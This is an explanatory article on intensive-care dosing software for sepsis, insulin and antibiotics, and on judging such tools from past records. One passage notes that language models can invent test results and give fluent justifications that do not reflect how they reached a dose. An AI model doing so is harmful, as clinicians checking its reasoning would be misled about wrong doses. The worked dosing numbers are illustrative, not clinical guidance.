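# Treatment-recommending software in intensive care and how clinicians should weigh its advice

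## What the software does at the bedside

Recommendation software in intensive care proposes a specific treatment or dose for an individual patient and leaves the decision to a clinician. It often shows a number on a tablet or screen near the bed, such as the amount of fluid to give over the next few hours or a new rate for a drug already running through a pump. Research groups have built many such programs from the records of earlier patients, and much of that work concerns sepsis.

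An intensive care unit (ICU) is the part of a hospital for patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Machines do some of the organs' work, such as a ventilator for the lungs or a dialysis machine for the kidneys. Monitors track heart rate and blood pressure continuously, and each nurse cares for only one or two patients. Staff adjust some drugs many times a day, whereas a doctor on an ordinary ward can prescribe a medicine in the morning and review it the next day.

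Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In septic shock, blood pressure stays too low even after the patient has been given intravenous fluid, and only drugs can keep it up. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, put hospital mortality in septic shock at over 40%. Brown, Sorensen and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-complexity measures of heart rate variability and the effect of vasopressor titration*, put it at 20–30%. The estimates probably differ because definitions of shock differ.

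Doctors use mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, to guide treatment. It is measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Intravenous fluid raises it by giving the heart more to pump, and drugs called vasopressors raise it mainly by narrowing the blood vessels. Noradrenaline (norepinephrine in the US) is the usual first choice of vasopressor, and vasopressin is a common second.

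### Why the dose keeps moving

The body clears noradrenaline so quickly that it has to be infused continuously to keep blood pressure stable (Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues, 2015, *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults*). As the patient gets better or worse, the infusion rate has to change. *Hypotension in ICU Patients Receiving Vasopressor Therapy* describes how too little of the drug leaves the organs short of blood, while too much strains the heart, can disturb its rhythm, and narrows the vessels so far that the tissues also get less blood.

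Brown and colleagues counted vasopressor dose increases in 95 patients with septic shock in two ICUs of a Utah hospital, all of whom needed at least one increase during the first day. The median patient had about 12 increases per 24 hours, and one had 49. An increase counted as successful if blood pressure then stayed above 60 mmHg for an hour with no further dose change. In the median patient, only 28% of increases succeeded.

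### Why no one can name the right dose

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the main international guideline, grades the certainty of each statement, and the grades for fluids and blood pressure are mostly modest. It recommends an initial blood pressure target of 65 mmHg over higher targets, with moderate certainty. For patients aged 65 or older, it suggests 60–65 mmHg, with low certainty. It also suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, with low certainty. If the organs are still short of blood after that, it suggests either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital, but doesn't specify a volume.

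Large trials have not settled how much fluid to give patients with sepsis after the initial dose. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews two trials that compared sparing with freer use of fluid at this stage. Neither found a difference in deaths, though one, in emergency departments, stopped early for futility after enrolling about two-thirds of its planned patients. The exact volume may matter little within the range that sensible doctors use, in which case software has little to gain by tuning it. Or fluid may help some patients and harm others, with the effects cancelling out in the average. People who build software to personalise fluid doses are assuming this second explanation is right. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto,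 Nishikimi and Shime, 2026) gives it some support by reporting that only about half of patients respond to fluid at all.

Vasopressor doses are also unsettled. A review by Hiroto and colleagues finds no standard starting dose for noradrenaline, though many trials begin at 0.05–0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min) and adjust from there. The review reports that vasopressin is usually added when noradrenaline reaches 0.25–0.50 mcg/kg/min, but the ICU in *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock* adds it above 0.1 mcg/kg/min if blood pressure is still inadequate. High doses are associated with disturbed heart rhythm, loss of blood supply to the limbs, and death. It is hard to tell how much of this the drug causes, because the sickest patients receive the most of it. The same problem affects every attempt to learn good doses from old records.

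### One invented patient, four kinds of system

A hypothetical patient, with invented numbers, shows how the systems differ. She weighs 70 kg, is under 65 years old, and has septic shock. After initial fluids, her mean arterial pressure is 60 mmHg, which is 5 mmHg below the usual target. Her doctor plans to give noradrenaline at 0.20 mcg/kg/min, but the software on the bedside tablet recommends 0.30.

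Neither dose is absurd, but the higher one is 50% larger and is above 0.25, where many doctors would already be considering vasopressin. In an observational study that Hiroto and colleagues cite, noradrenaline at about the higher dose raised blood pressure much less than it did at lower doses. So the disagreement is partly about how much noradrenaline to give and partly about whether increasing it is still the right treatment.

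An **alarm** compares a measurement with a limit. If the nurse has set the monitor's lower limit at 65, the alarm sounds at a reading of 60, even if a kinked tube or a badly placed sensor caused the reading. The staff decide what to do next.

A **risk score** estimates the chance of some event, such as sepsis in the next few hours. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes how these scores are usually built. Developers feed a program the vital signs of many patients, some of whom developed sepsis, and the program then flags new patients at elevated risk. A sepsis score is no use for the invented patient, because she already has sepsis. A score for her risk of death might be high without showing whether 0.20 or 0.30 is better.

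A **recommendation** specifies a treatment, such as a dose of 0.30 mcg/kg/min for the invented patient. It relies on a claim about what would happen under one dose compared with another, which is much harder to check than a forecast. A hospital can check a high sepsis score by waiting to see whether the patient develops sepsis, but if the invented patient gets 0.20, no one can observe how she would have done on 0.30.

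A **closed loop** changes the treatment itself, without a clinician approving each step. In her case the pump would move to 0.30 on its own, measure the effect and adjust again. A pacemaker works this way, sensing the heartbeat and firing automatically. Habli and colleagues point out that the software in pacemakers and infusion pumps has until now had tightly defined functions so that its behaviour stays predictable. Letting a program that learned from records run a vasopressor would be very different.

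A wrong number from recommendation software harms the patient only if a clinician acts on it or abandons a better plan because of it, whereas a closed-loop system delivers the wrong dose without waiting for a clinician's approval.

### From the monitor to the pump and back

The software bases its recommendations on data from several sources. In the Utah units, the electronic patient record logged pump rates automatically and stored heart rate and blood pressure every 30 seconds. Laboratories send blood results, nurses enter much of what no device reports, and doctors add diagnoses and notes. Any of these sources can introduce errors. Suppose someone enters the invented patient's weight as 80 kg when she weighs 70 kg. A pump set to 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute would then deliver 24 micrograms a minute, which is 0.34 micrograms per kilogram per minute at her actual weight.

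The software turns these data into a proposal. The best-known research prototype is the AI Clinician, which a group at Imperial College London developed using a method that learns from the outcomes of past patients. Habli and colleagues describe a program that takes 48 features from the record and recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor, in broad bands, for each four-hour window. That interval does not match bedside practice well. A nurse in Utah raised the dose 12 times a day, or about every two hours, so a single four-hour recommendation would have to cover a period in which the dose typically rose twice.

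Some information relevant to treatment never enters the patient's record. Habli and colleagues give the example of unmeasured fluid loss, such as through sweat and breath. The software may recommend more fluid based on incomplete figures when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. Habli and colleagues also mention a wildly abnormal blood result that an experienced doctor ignores because the sample was probably faulty, but that a program may treat as accurate.

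A clinician then decides whether to follow the advice. For the invented patient, the doctor can accept 0.30, change it (say, to 0.25, or to 0.20 with vasopressin added), or refuse it and keep her own 0.20. Any decision that differs from the software's is called an override, whether the clinician considered the advice carefully or never looked at the tablet.

Who may change a dose depends on the hospital and the country. Habli and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which doctors set the general plan and nurses make the minute-by-minute changes. In the Utah units, bedside nurses mostly adjusted vasopressors at their own discretion. Brazil is stricter. *Nurse autonomy in the management of vasoactive drugs* cites opinions from two regional nursing councils there that let nurses contribute to the decision but reserve dose changes to physicians. A tablet computer displaying the software's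 advice would therefore need different users in different places. If it shows a new dose to a nurse who may not change it, the advice has to wait for a doctor. If it shows the dose only to a doctor who is at another bed, the nurse may have changed the rate twice before the doctor sees it.

*Knowledge, attitude, and practice of vasoactive agents infusions* cites an Australian study which found that nurses often keep blood pressure above the target range to guard against a sudden drop. A program trained on records of such care learns from doses that include this margin.

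Someone then has to set the pump, which runs in millilitres per hour. For a 70 kg patient, 0.20 mcg/kg/min is 0.84 mg of noradrenaline an hour, and 0.30 is 1.26 mg. The volume depends on the concentration in the syringe. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* describes a protocol with six permitted concentrations, from 0.17 to 1 mg per mL. At the lowest, going from 0.20 to 0.30 mcg/kg/min raises the pump rate from about 4.9 to 7.4 mL an hour. At 0.50 mg per mL, the rate rises from about 1.7 to 2.5 mL an hour. A smart pump does this conversion, but someone has to supply the right weight and concentration.

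The new rate and the next pressure readings go back into the record, and the software calculates again. Those readings may not reflect the new dose. Greau and colleagues warn that replacing an empty syringe with a full one can interrupt the flow of the drug and destabilise the circulation. A nurse who has just changed the syringe knows why the pressure dipped, but unless the record also shows the change, the software may calculate that the patient needs more drug.

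### How much of this is in routine use in 2026

Some health systems already run risk scores for sepsis, according to Emory University. Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) report in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* that vendors increasingly sell ready-made tools for spotting sepsis and deterioration. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 255-bed community hospital whose system screens every inpatient automatically. Much of this software is used in emergency departments and on general wards, before a patient reaches intensive care.

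Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 1,263 studies of AI for adult intensive care from July 2020 to June 2024. None of the 49 models they list under treatment recommendation had entered the clinical workflow. Nor had any large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, or any model from the 40 studies that used reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a method that learns which action in each situation leads to the highest expected later reward, here usually survival. The review placed every study on a nine-step scale from first idea to full integration in practice. Only 25 studies, or 2%, had put a model into a clinical environment, and none had reached the last step. Five of the 25 were in silent running, where the software works on live data but staff see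 none of its output.

The review counts only published studies, so it would not include a product that a company sells without publishing research on it. It lists studies of mechanical ventilation separately, and three of those did test effectiveness. It also leaves out programs that did not learn from large datasets, such as older dosing calculators that use a formula to work out an insulin rate or an antibiotic dose. These calculators are commercial products and also count as recommendation software. Evidence about them is of little use to a hospital considering a program that learned its doses from records, and vice versa.

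More recent work has not much changed the evidence for learned systems. In May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still called most of the data on individualised fluid strategies retrospective and hypothesis-generating. One of the newest prototypes, VentPilot, recommends ventilator settings. Nonalgorithmic describes it in *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a blog post on the journal paper. VentPilot's developers, from Seoul National University Hospital and three American institutions, built it using the records of 3,002 adults and tested it on those of another 1,294, most of them from the Mayo Clinic. No patient in the study had been assigned to treatment under its guidance.

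## How the software arrives at a dose

Every dosing program has a goal that its designers chose. For insulin programs the goal is a range of blood glucose, for antibiotic programs it is a drug level in the blood, and for the AI Clinician it is survival. The goal affects how soon anyone can tell that a dose was wrong. A nurse can measure glucose an hour or two after changing the insulin, but the AI Clinician's developers judged success by whether patients were alive at 90 days.

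### Insulin and a glucose range

Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose, even if they have never had diabetes. Insulin lowers it, but too much can push it dangerously low. The right dose changes as illness, feeding and drugs such as steroids alter the body's response to insulin.

*Continuous glucose control in the ICU*, the report of a 2013 expert meeting, describes two main types of insulin algorithm. An error-correcting algorithm adjusts the dose using a weighted sum of how far glucose is from the target now, which way it is moving, and how far off it has been in the past. If two patients both have a glucose of 150 mg/dL, the trend term adds more insulin for the one whose glucose is rising. A predictive algorithm uses a mathematical model of how glucose responds to insulin to estimate a dose's effect before recommending it. It can allow in advance for the sugar from a tube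 feed that is about to start, while an error-correcting algorithm reacts only once glucose has risen.

LOGIC-Insulin, developed in Leuven, Belgium, combines feedback with prediction. Van Herpe, Mesotten and colleagues (2013), in *LOGIC-Insulin Algorithm–Guided Versus Nurse-Directed Blood Glucose Control During Critical Illness*, give its target blood glucose as 80–110 mg/dL (4.4–6.1 mmol/L), the normal fasting range for a healthy person. Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues (2017), in *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, describe the program's two-phase patient model. One phase uses the patient's profile and facts known at admission, such as diabetes and the severity of illness. The other uses the profile together with blood glucose, the insulin doses given so far, steroids and nutrition. Presumably the program needs the admission facts because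 a new patient has no history of responses to insulin.

The program then recommends an insulin dose, or sugar if glucose is too low, and a time for the next measurement. According to *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, the interval runs from one to four hours and depends on how stable glucose has been and how stable the program expects it to be. The nurse confirms or overrules the advice.

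Dubois and colleagues outline LOGIC-Insulin's model without giving its equations. An earlier design from the same group, which may have used different equations, gives some idea of how such a program adapts to a patient. In *The application of Model Predictive Control to normalize glycemia*, Van Herpe, Haverbeke and colleagues fitted a model of glucose and insulin to each patient separately and refitted it as new measurements came in. If glucose fell less than the model had predicted, refitting would weaken the modelled response to insulin and raise the next dose.

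STAR, another insulin program, accounts for its uncertainty when calculating treatment. *Pilot proof of concept clinical trials of Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control* describes how it uses recent glucose readings to make an hourly estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly the body responds to a given amount of insulin. STAR then uses data from earlier patients to forecast how much that sensitivity might change over the next one to three hours. *Risk and reward* explains that STAR converts the range of sensitivities into a range of glucose values and adjusts treatment so that the chance of glucose falling below 4.4 mmol/L is 5%.

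Suppose, with invented numbers, that STAR compares three insulin rates for a patient whose glucose is 8.0 mmol/L. There is a 5% chance that glucose will end up below 5.2 at 2 units an hour, below 4.4 at 3 units, and below 3.7 at 4 units. The rule selects 3 units because 4 units carries too much risk of low glucose, even though it might bring the average patient closer to the middle of the range.

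Insulin programs depend heavily on the data staff enter. If a nurse stops a patient's feed before a scan and doesn't record it, the program will keep accounting for sugar the patient is no longer receiving and may recommend too much insulin. LOGIC-Insulin warns about possible errors in the nutrition entry, but it can't detect whether the feed is running. It also has no glucose data between measurements.

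The program also does not work out whether the target range is right for the patient. In the trial by Dubois and colleagues, the hospitals in Leuven and Hasselt used 80–110 mg/dL and the one in Amsterdam used 90–145. The researchers note that large multicentre trials failed to reproduce the benefit of tight control seen in single hospitals, and that deaths rose under tight control in one of those trials, NICE-SUGAR. If a hospital sets the range too low, a more accurate algorithm will keep more patients' glucose too low.

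### Antibiotics and a drug level

Patients usually receive standard doses of antibiotics, but the resulting concentrations vary. *Right Dose Right Now* (Roggeveen, Fleuren and colleagues, 2019) cites a study that found up to a 500-fold variation in antibiotic concentrations among critically ill patients, with fewer than half reaching the best target. Sepsis can speed up drug removal by increasing blood flow, or slow it by damaging the kidneys. Large volumes of intravenous fluid can also change how widely the drug spreads through the body.

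AutoKinetics, which Roggeveen and colleagues developed in Amsterdam, recommends doses of four antibiotics. The team searched for published models of how each drug moves through critically ill patients, tested the candidates on measured drug levels, and calibrated the best one for each drug. The software feeds the model data from the patient's electronic record, including laboratory results and readings from monitors and life-support machines. It then plots past and expected drug concentrations and recommends a dose and how often to give it.

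For ciprofloxacin, AutoKinetics targets a 24-hour exposure of more than 125 times the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), which is the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria from growing. Exposure is the area under the curve of drug concentration against time. If the MIC is 0.5 mg/L, the target is an exposure above 125 × 0.5 = 62.5 mg·h/L, equivalent to a steady concentration of about 2.6 mg/L over 24 hours.

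The dose then depends on clearance, which is the volume of blood plasma that the body clears of the drug each hour. Once the amount going in balances the amount going out, a simple relation holds for a drug given into a vein:

daily dose = clearance × target exposure

A patient with a clearance of 12 L/h needs 12 × 62.5 = 750 mg a day, and one with a clearance of 20 L/h needs 1,250 mg. One of the two trial hospitals routinely gave 400 mg every 12 hours, or 800 mg a day. That would give the first patient an exposure of about 67, just above the target, but the second only 40. The full models also estimate the volume through which the drug spreads, which matters most for the first doses, before intake and removal have balanced.

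AutoKinetics first estimates clearance from the model and the patient's record. When a measured drug level is available, it updates the estimate by a Bayesian method, which weighs the model's prediction against the measurement. Suppose the first estimate is 12 L/h, but the measured level is low enough to suggest 20. Because one sample may be inaccurate or mistimed, the software might raise the estimate only to 17, which would increase the daily dose from 750 to about 1,060 mg. Further samples that also suggested 20 would move the estimate closer to that figure.

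Two of the other drugs, ceftriaxone and meropenem, have a different kind of target. Their concentration should always stay above four times the MIC, so the spacing of doses matters as well as the total. For example, if a hypothetical drug's concentration starts at 64 mg/L after a dose and halves every two hours, it reaches a required minimum of 8 mg/L after six hours. A patient who gets the drug every eight hours would spend the last two hours of each interval below target. Doubling each dose would fix this, but so would giving the original dose every six hours, which uses a third less drug over a day.

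The recommended dose is sensitive to the MIC, which doctors often don't know when treatment starts. When Roggeveen and colleagues assessed whether patients reached the target, they assumed an MIC of 1 mg/L unless the laboratory had measured it (the protocol prints the unit as mg/ml, which must be a mistake). Using that value in the ciprofloxacin example doubles the doses to 1,500 and 2,500 mg, so the assumed MIC changes the dose more than the difference in clearance between the two patients does.

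AutoKinetics leaves the choice of antibiotic and the length of treatment to the doctor. If the bacteria resist the drug, or the infection is an abscess that needs draining, the dose can meet the software's target without curing the patient.

### Survival and the records of past patients

No formula links a vasopressor dose to survival in the way that clearance links an antibiotic dose to exposure. The AI Clinician therefore uses reinforcement learning to estimate the link from what happened to earlier patients. It learned from choices that doctors had already made for their own reasons. IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* describes the method as trial and error, with the program trying actions at random. Programs do learn games that way, but the AI Clinician did not, because no one could let software try random doses on patients in septic shock.

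Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, started with 17,083 patients from the intensive care units of one Boston teaching hospital. They built the model on a random 80% of these patients (13,666), used the other 20% to help choose among versions of it, and tested it on 79,073 separate admissions from other US hospitals. In Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, an Imperial College news article, the senior author Aldo Faisal says an intensive care doctor sees roughly 15,000 patients before retiring, which is slightly more than the 13,666 from which the program learned its doses. Faisal contrasts the doctor's total with the nearly 100,000 patients he says the system has seen, but most of those were used only for testing.

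The AI Clinician's four-hour steps cover up to 72 hours of each patient's record around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values of the 48 variables, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Each group is a *state*, a summary of the patient's condition at one time. Fewer states would have grouped together patients who differ in important ways, and more than 1,000 would have left many states with very little data.

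An *action* is a treatment choice for one four-hour step. The team divided vasopressor doses into five bands: none, up to 0.08, 0.08–0.22, 0.22–0.45, and above 0.45 mcg/kg/min. They also divided fluid doses into five bands: none, up to 50, 50–180, 180–530, and above 530 mL per four hours. The program picks one of the 25 possible combinations and displays the median dose for each of its two bands.

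For the invented patient from the previous section, the doctor's 0.20 mcg/kg/min and the software's 0.30 fall in neighbouring bands, so the program can compare them. A recommendation of 0.30 from such a program means a dose somewhere between 0.22 and 0.45, so the program would treat 0.25 and 0.40 as the same action, even though the second dose is 60% larger.

The *reward* is the number the program tries to maximise. Each patient's record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. There were no earlier rewards, so the program got no credit for raising blood pressure. The expected *return* is the average reward that follows from a given point. If 80% of patients survive, it is 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 100 = 60. If 70% survive, it is 70 − 30 = 40. Each percentage point of survival therefore adds two points of return.

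The program also discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 18 steps (three days) away counts for about 83% of its full value. The examples here leave out the discount.

An *action value* is the expected return from giving a particular treatment in a particular state and then following a set of rules afterwards. To estimate it, the program counts where patients in that state went next after each treatment. Suppose 60% of patients in the invented patient's state who received the higher vasopressor band moved to a state with a value of 80, and 40% moved to a state with a value of 30. The action value is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. If 20% of those on the lower band moved to the better state and 80% to the worse one, its action value is 40. The program would recommend the higher band, since its value is equivalent to an estimated 80% survival, compared with 70% for the lower band.

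A *policy* is a rule that assigns a treatment to every state. The value of the next state depends on how doctors treat the patient there, so the program has to work out all the states together. It starts with a random policy and calculates the value of each state under it. Then it switches each state to the action with the highest value and repeats both steps until no switch brings an improvement. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records from the same hospital, describes the final policy as taking the action with the largest estimated value in each state.

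The estimate of 60 for the higher dose therefore assumes that the team will follow the software at every later step. If the doctor accepts 0.30 now but goes back to her own plan in four hours, the estimate no longer applies to the patient's treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model from different random selections of the data and kept the one with the best estimated performance, based on past records. The reliability of such estimates is a separate problem. In the test hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the chosen version would have raised this to 30%. On average it also recommended less fluid than doctors gave.

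### Treatments that few patients received

Suppose that doctors gave an unusual combination of fluid and vasopressor to only three patients in a particular state, and all three survived. The estimated return is 100. A common treatment that 80 out of 100 patients survived scores only 60, so a program that picks the highest number would choose the unusual one. But if the true survival rate with the unusual treatment is 70%, all three patients would survive 34% of the time by luck. Because the program compares up to 25 treatments in each state, there are many chances for one to score highest by luck.

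*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a criticism that Jeter and colleagues made in 2019. In severely ill patients, the usual treatments have consistently low rewards because many of the patients die, while the estimated rewards for rarer treatments may be high but noisy. A program could then learn to recommend dangerous treatments to the sickest patients.

In the original paper, Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by excluding transitions seen fewer than five times, to restrict the program to treatments that clinicians had chosen fairly often. This rule would have excluded the treatment with three survivors. In their 2019 reply to the criticism, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action.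 They also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used their own model and a much smaller group of patients, so their results did not test the AI Clinician.

The precaution removes the worst cases, but five patients is a low threshold. If ten equally good treatments each have a true survival rate of 70%, and five patients receive each one, there is an 84% chance that at least one will show 100% survival. Luck still affects the AI Clinician's estimates, though less than this example suggests, because it estimates a treatment's value from the states that patients moved to next, and the values of those states are based on more patients.

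In the 237 states outside those 513, nearly a third of the total, 5% of clinicians or fewer had done what the program recommends. The reply reports an average of about 14.4 steps per patient, so 13,666 patients would supply roughly 197,000 steps, or about 260 per state. In a state of average size, 5% is about 13 steps, and several of those could come from the same patient. This is weak evidence for recommending a treatment that most clinicians did not choose.

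Raising the threshold would make each estimate more reliable but would limit the program to what doctors already do most often. The advice is most useful where it departs from common practice, but the records have the least data there. Many later programs replace the 750 states with a neural network that takes the patient's measurements directly. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) argues that such methods are also unlikely to perform well where data are sparse.

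### What the four-hour summaries leave out

The AI Clinician converts all vasopressors into an equivalent dose of noradrenaline. It therefore can't distinguish raising noradrenaline from adding vasopressin, and that choice is a large part of the decision for the invented patient. It also can't recommend antibiotics or surgery to remove the source of infection.

Averaging hides changes within each four-hour step. A patient whose mean arterial pressure was 50 mmHg for two hours and 70 for the next two has the same average as one who stayed at 60 throughout. Komorowski and colleagues concede in their reply that four-hour steps are coarse, and describe them as a compromise between the data available and the ability to model sudden changes.

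The method also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. One patient may reach a state while recovering and another while getting worse. Unless some of the 48 variables reflect the difference, both get the same recommendation.

Another problem is that the records list each laboratory result at the time a nurse took the sample, although doctors received it later. During development, the program could therefore use results that nobody at the bedside had yet. When Komorowski and colleagues shifted the slower tests by four hours, the estimated value of the policy hardly changed. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues still saw the delay as an obstacle to real-time use and built versions of their model that don't use laboratory results (*A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, 2024).

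Information that never enters the record is harder to adjust for. If a doctor gives a patient more vasopressor because of cold, mottled skin that nobody has charted, the program can't allow for how ill the patient was, and the higher dose will look harmful. Lower doses can look harmful if doctors hold back treatment from patients they think are dying. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment had apparently been withdrawn, because the doses those patients received were no longer meant to keep them alive. They identified these patients from the pattern of deaths and stopped vasopressors, which can't catch every case where a doctor had lowered the goals of care without recording it.

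### Choosing the reward

Komorowski and colleagues chose survival as the reward because it matters to patients and because better short-term readings don't reliably lead to survival. Their reply cites trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels failed to help patients or left them worse off. A program rewarded for good blood pressure might learn to give whatever dose produces a good reading.

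Survival also has drawbacks as a goal. It is known only at the end, after as many as 18 treatment decisions, so the program has to work out how much each one contributed. It also counts everyone who lives as an equal success. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, point out that two survivors may differ greatly in their complications and in how well they recover. They had a large language model read discharge summaries and grade each patient's course from 1 (a rapid and possibly avoidable death) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). They then trained a reward on pairs of patients so that the patient with the better grade scored higher.

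In past records, the resulting policy was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was about the same as with survival-based rewards. No patient received treatment under it. The reward reflects more than survival, but it depends on how doctors write discharge summaries and how a language model interprets them. Two hospitals that train the same method on the same patients could get different dose recommendations because they value outcomes differently.

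### Language models as advisers

Tan and colleagues used the language model only to grade records, and a separate reinforcement learning program chose the doses. A language model can also recommend a treatment directly. It first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing. Its developers then train it further to give answers that people rate as helpful or that pass some check. For a bedside question, software gives the model parts of the patient's record and an instruction. The model calculates which fragments are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before giving an answer.

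If such a model recommends 0.30 mcg/kg/min for the invented patient, the number comes from the details about her in the prompt and from patterns in text, including guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The model has not counted how many similar patients survived on each dose, and it has no equation for her blood pressure unless someone connects it to a program that has one.

This lets it read free-text notes, so it might pick up a comment that the pressure sensor is unreliable. It might also suggest adding vasopressin, which the AI Clinician cannot recommend, and it can output a request for more information before recommending anything.

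A language model also makes different mistakes from the AI Clinician. The AI Clinician can only choose among 25 combinations, so even its worst recommendation is one that doctors gave to similar patients. A language model can produce any number, including one with a misplaced decimal point or with micrograms turned into milligrams. It may also state a test result that isn't in the record. Its answer can change when someone rewords the question or runs the same question again. Tan and colleagues used settings that reduce the variation between runs, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong.

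Errors are also harder to trace with a language model. If AutoKinetics recommends too much ciprofloxacin, a pharmacist can check the clearance, the MIC and the multiplication. A language model will usually give reasons for its dose, but it generates them in the same way as the dose, and they may not reflect how it reached the number, so a wrong dose can come with as fluent an explanation as a right one. For this reason, Tan and colleagues had three clinicians independently grade 150 of the summaries rather than rely on the model's written justifications alone.

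To reduce arithmetic errors, the language model can pass the patient's details to a conventional dosing program, which does the calculation. The model still has to pick the right inputs, such as the correct weight when two notes list different ones.

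## Judging a tool from past patient records

A trade-press article, *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, reported that the system matched or beat the human doctors' decision 98% of the time. That figure was calculated from the records of patients whom doctors had treated without the system's advice. No doctor had yet treated a patient on that advice, so nobody had seen how patients fared when doctors followed it.

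Off-policy evaluation estimates how a treatment policy would have performed, using records of patients treated under other policies. Most claims that treatment software "outperforms doctors" rely on this method. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know how many patients actually contribute to the estimate and why their doctors chose the treatments they did.

### Letting a few patients stand in for many

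The AI Clinician's developers used a method called importance weighting, which looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the software would have recommended. Suppose a patient's doctors made three choices, and the policy would have made the same three. From the records, the developers estimate that doctors make these choices for similar patients with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The patient's weight is:

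1 / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 1 / 0.01 = 100

Only about one similar patient in 100 would have received that sequence of treatments, so this patient also stands in for the other 99. A patient whose doctors diverged from the policy at any step gets a weight of 0, because her record can't show what the policy's choice would have done. (Some developers let the policy make other choices with a small probability, and then she gets a very small weight instead.)

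The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes:

(sum of weight × outcome) / (sum of weights)

A few patients can dominate this average. The *effective sample size* shows how many equally weighted patients would give an estimate of about the same reliability:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In an example with ten patients, nine have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 91. The weights add up to 100, and the squared weights add up to 9 + 8,281 = 8,290. The effective sample size is 100² / 8,290, or about 1.2 patients. If the heavily weighted patient survives and the other nine die, the method's estimate of survival under the policy is 91%.

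The longer a patient's record, the less likely it is that doctors made the recommended choice at every step. The AI Clinician's patients had about 14 four-hour steps each. If doctors had an even chance of making the recommended choice at each step, one patient in 16,384 would match all the way through. At that rate, the developers would expect no complete match among the 3,417 patients they used to choose among their 500 models, and about five among the 79,073 admissions from other hospitals.

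The weights also depend on the doctors' probabilities, which the developers have to estimate. If each estimate is 10% too low, the errors compound over 14 steps and make the patient's weight more than four times too large.

### A score that leaves almost no deaths

In the test hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues estimated a median value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the software's. The AI Clinician's scale runs from −100 to +100, so these values correspond to about 78% and 92% survival if the discount on later rewards is ignored.

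The second number, 84.5, is hard to believe once the discount is included. At 1% per step and an average of 14.4 steps, a group in which every patient survived would score only about 87. In the records, 16.4% of the patients died in hospital, which converts to a score of about 58 and fits the doctors' score. By the same conversion, a score of 84.5 means that fewer than 2% would have died. The conversion is rough because the average of 14.4 steps comes from the Boston records. Even so, the trials of fluid volume found no difference in deaths, and better doses of fluid and vasopressor are very unlikely to prevent nine deaths in ten.

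An invented example shows how importance weighting can produce such a score. Of 200 patients, 100 are stable, and 95% of them survive. The other 100 are very ill, and 50% of them survive. The policy doesn't change anyone's outcome, so its true survival rate is 72.5%. Each patient needs three decisions. Doctors make the same choice as the policy 90% of the time for stable patients, for whom the choice is usually obvious, and 10% of the time for very ill ones.

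About 73 stable patients match the policy on all three decisions. Each very ill patient has a one in 1,000 chance of matching, so about nine times out of ten none of the 100 matches, and the estimate of about 95% survival comes entirely from stable patients. In the remaining cases, usually one very ill patient matches, and that patient's weight of 1,000 exceeds the combined weight of all the stable patients. These errors would average out over an enormous number of records, but a developer has only one set.

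Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made this objection to the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in most of the 500 versions in the original paper, a policy of giving nobody any fluid or vasopressor scored higher than the doctors. They concluded that the evaluation left out the hard cases, because a patient who died despite good care lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

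They also rebuilt the method with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. Their version scored much higher than the doctors, but for one patient it recommended no treatment for hours while mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg.

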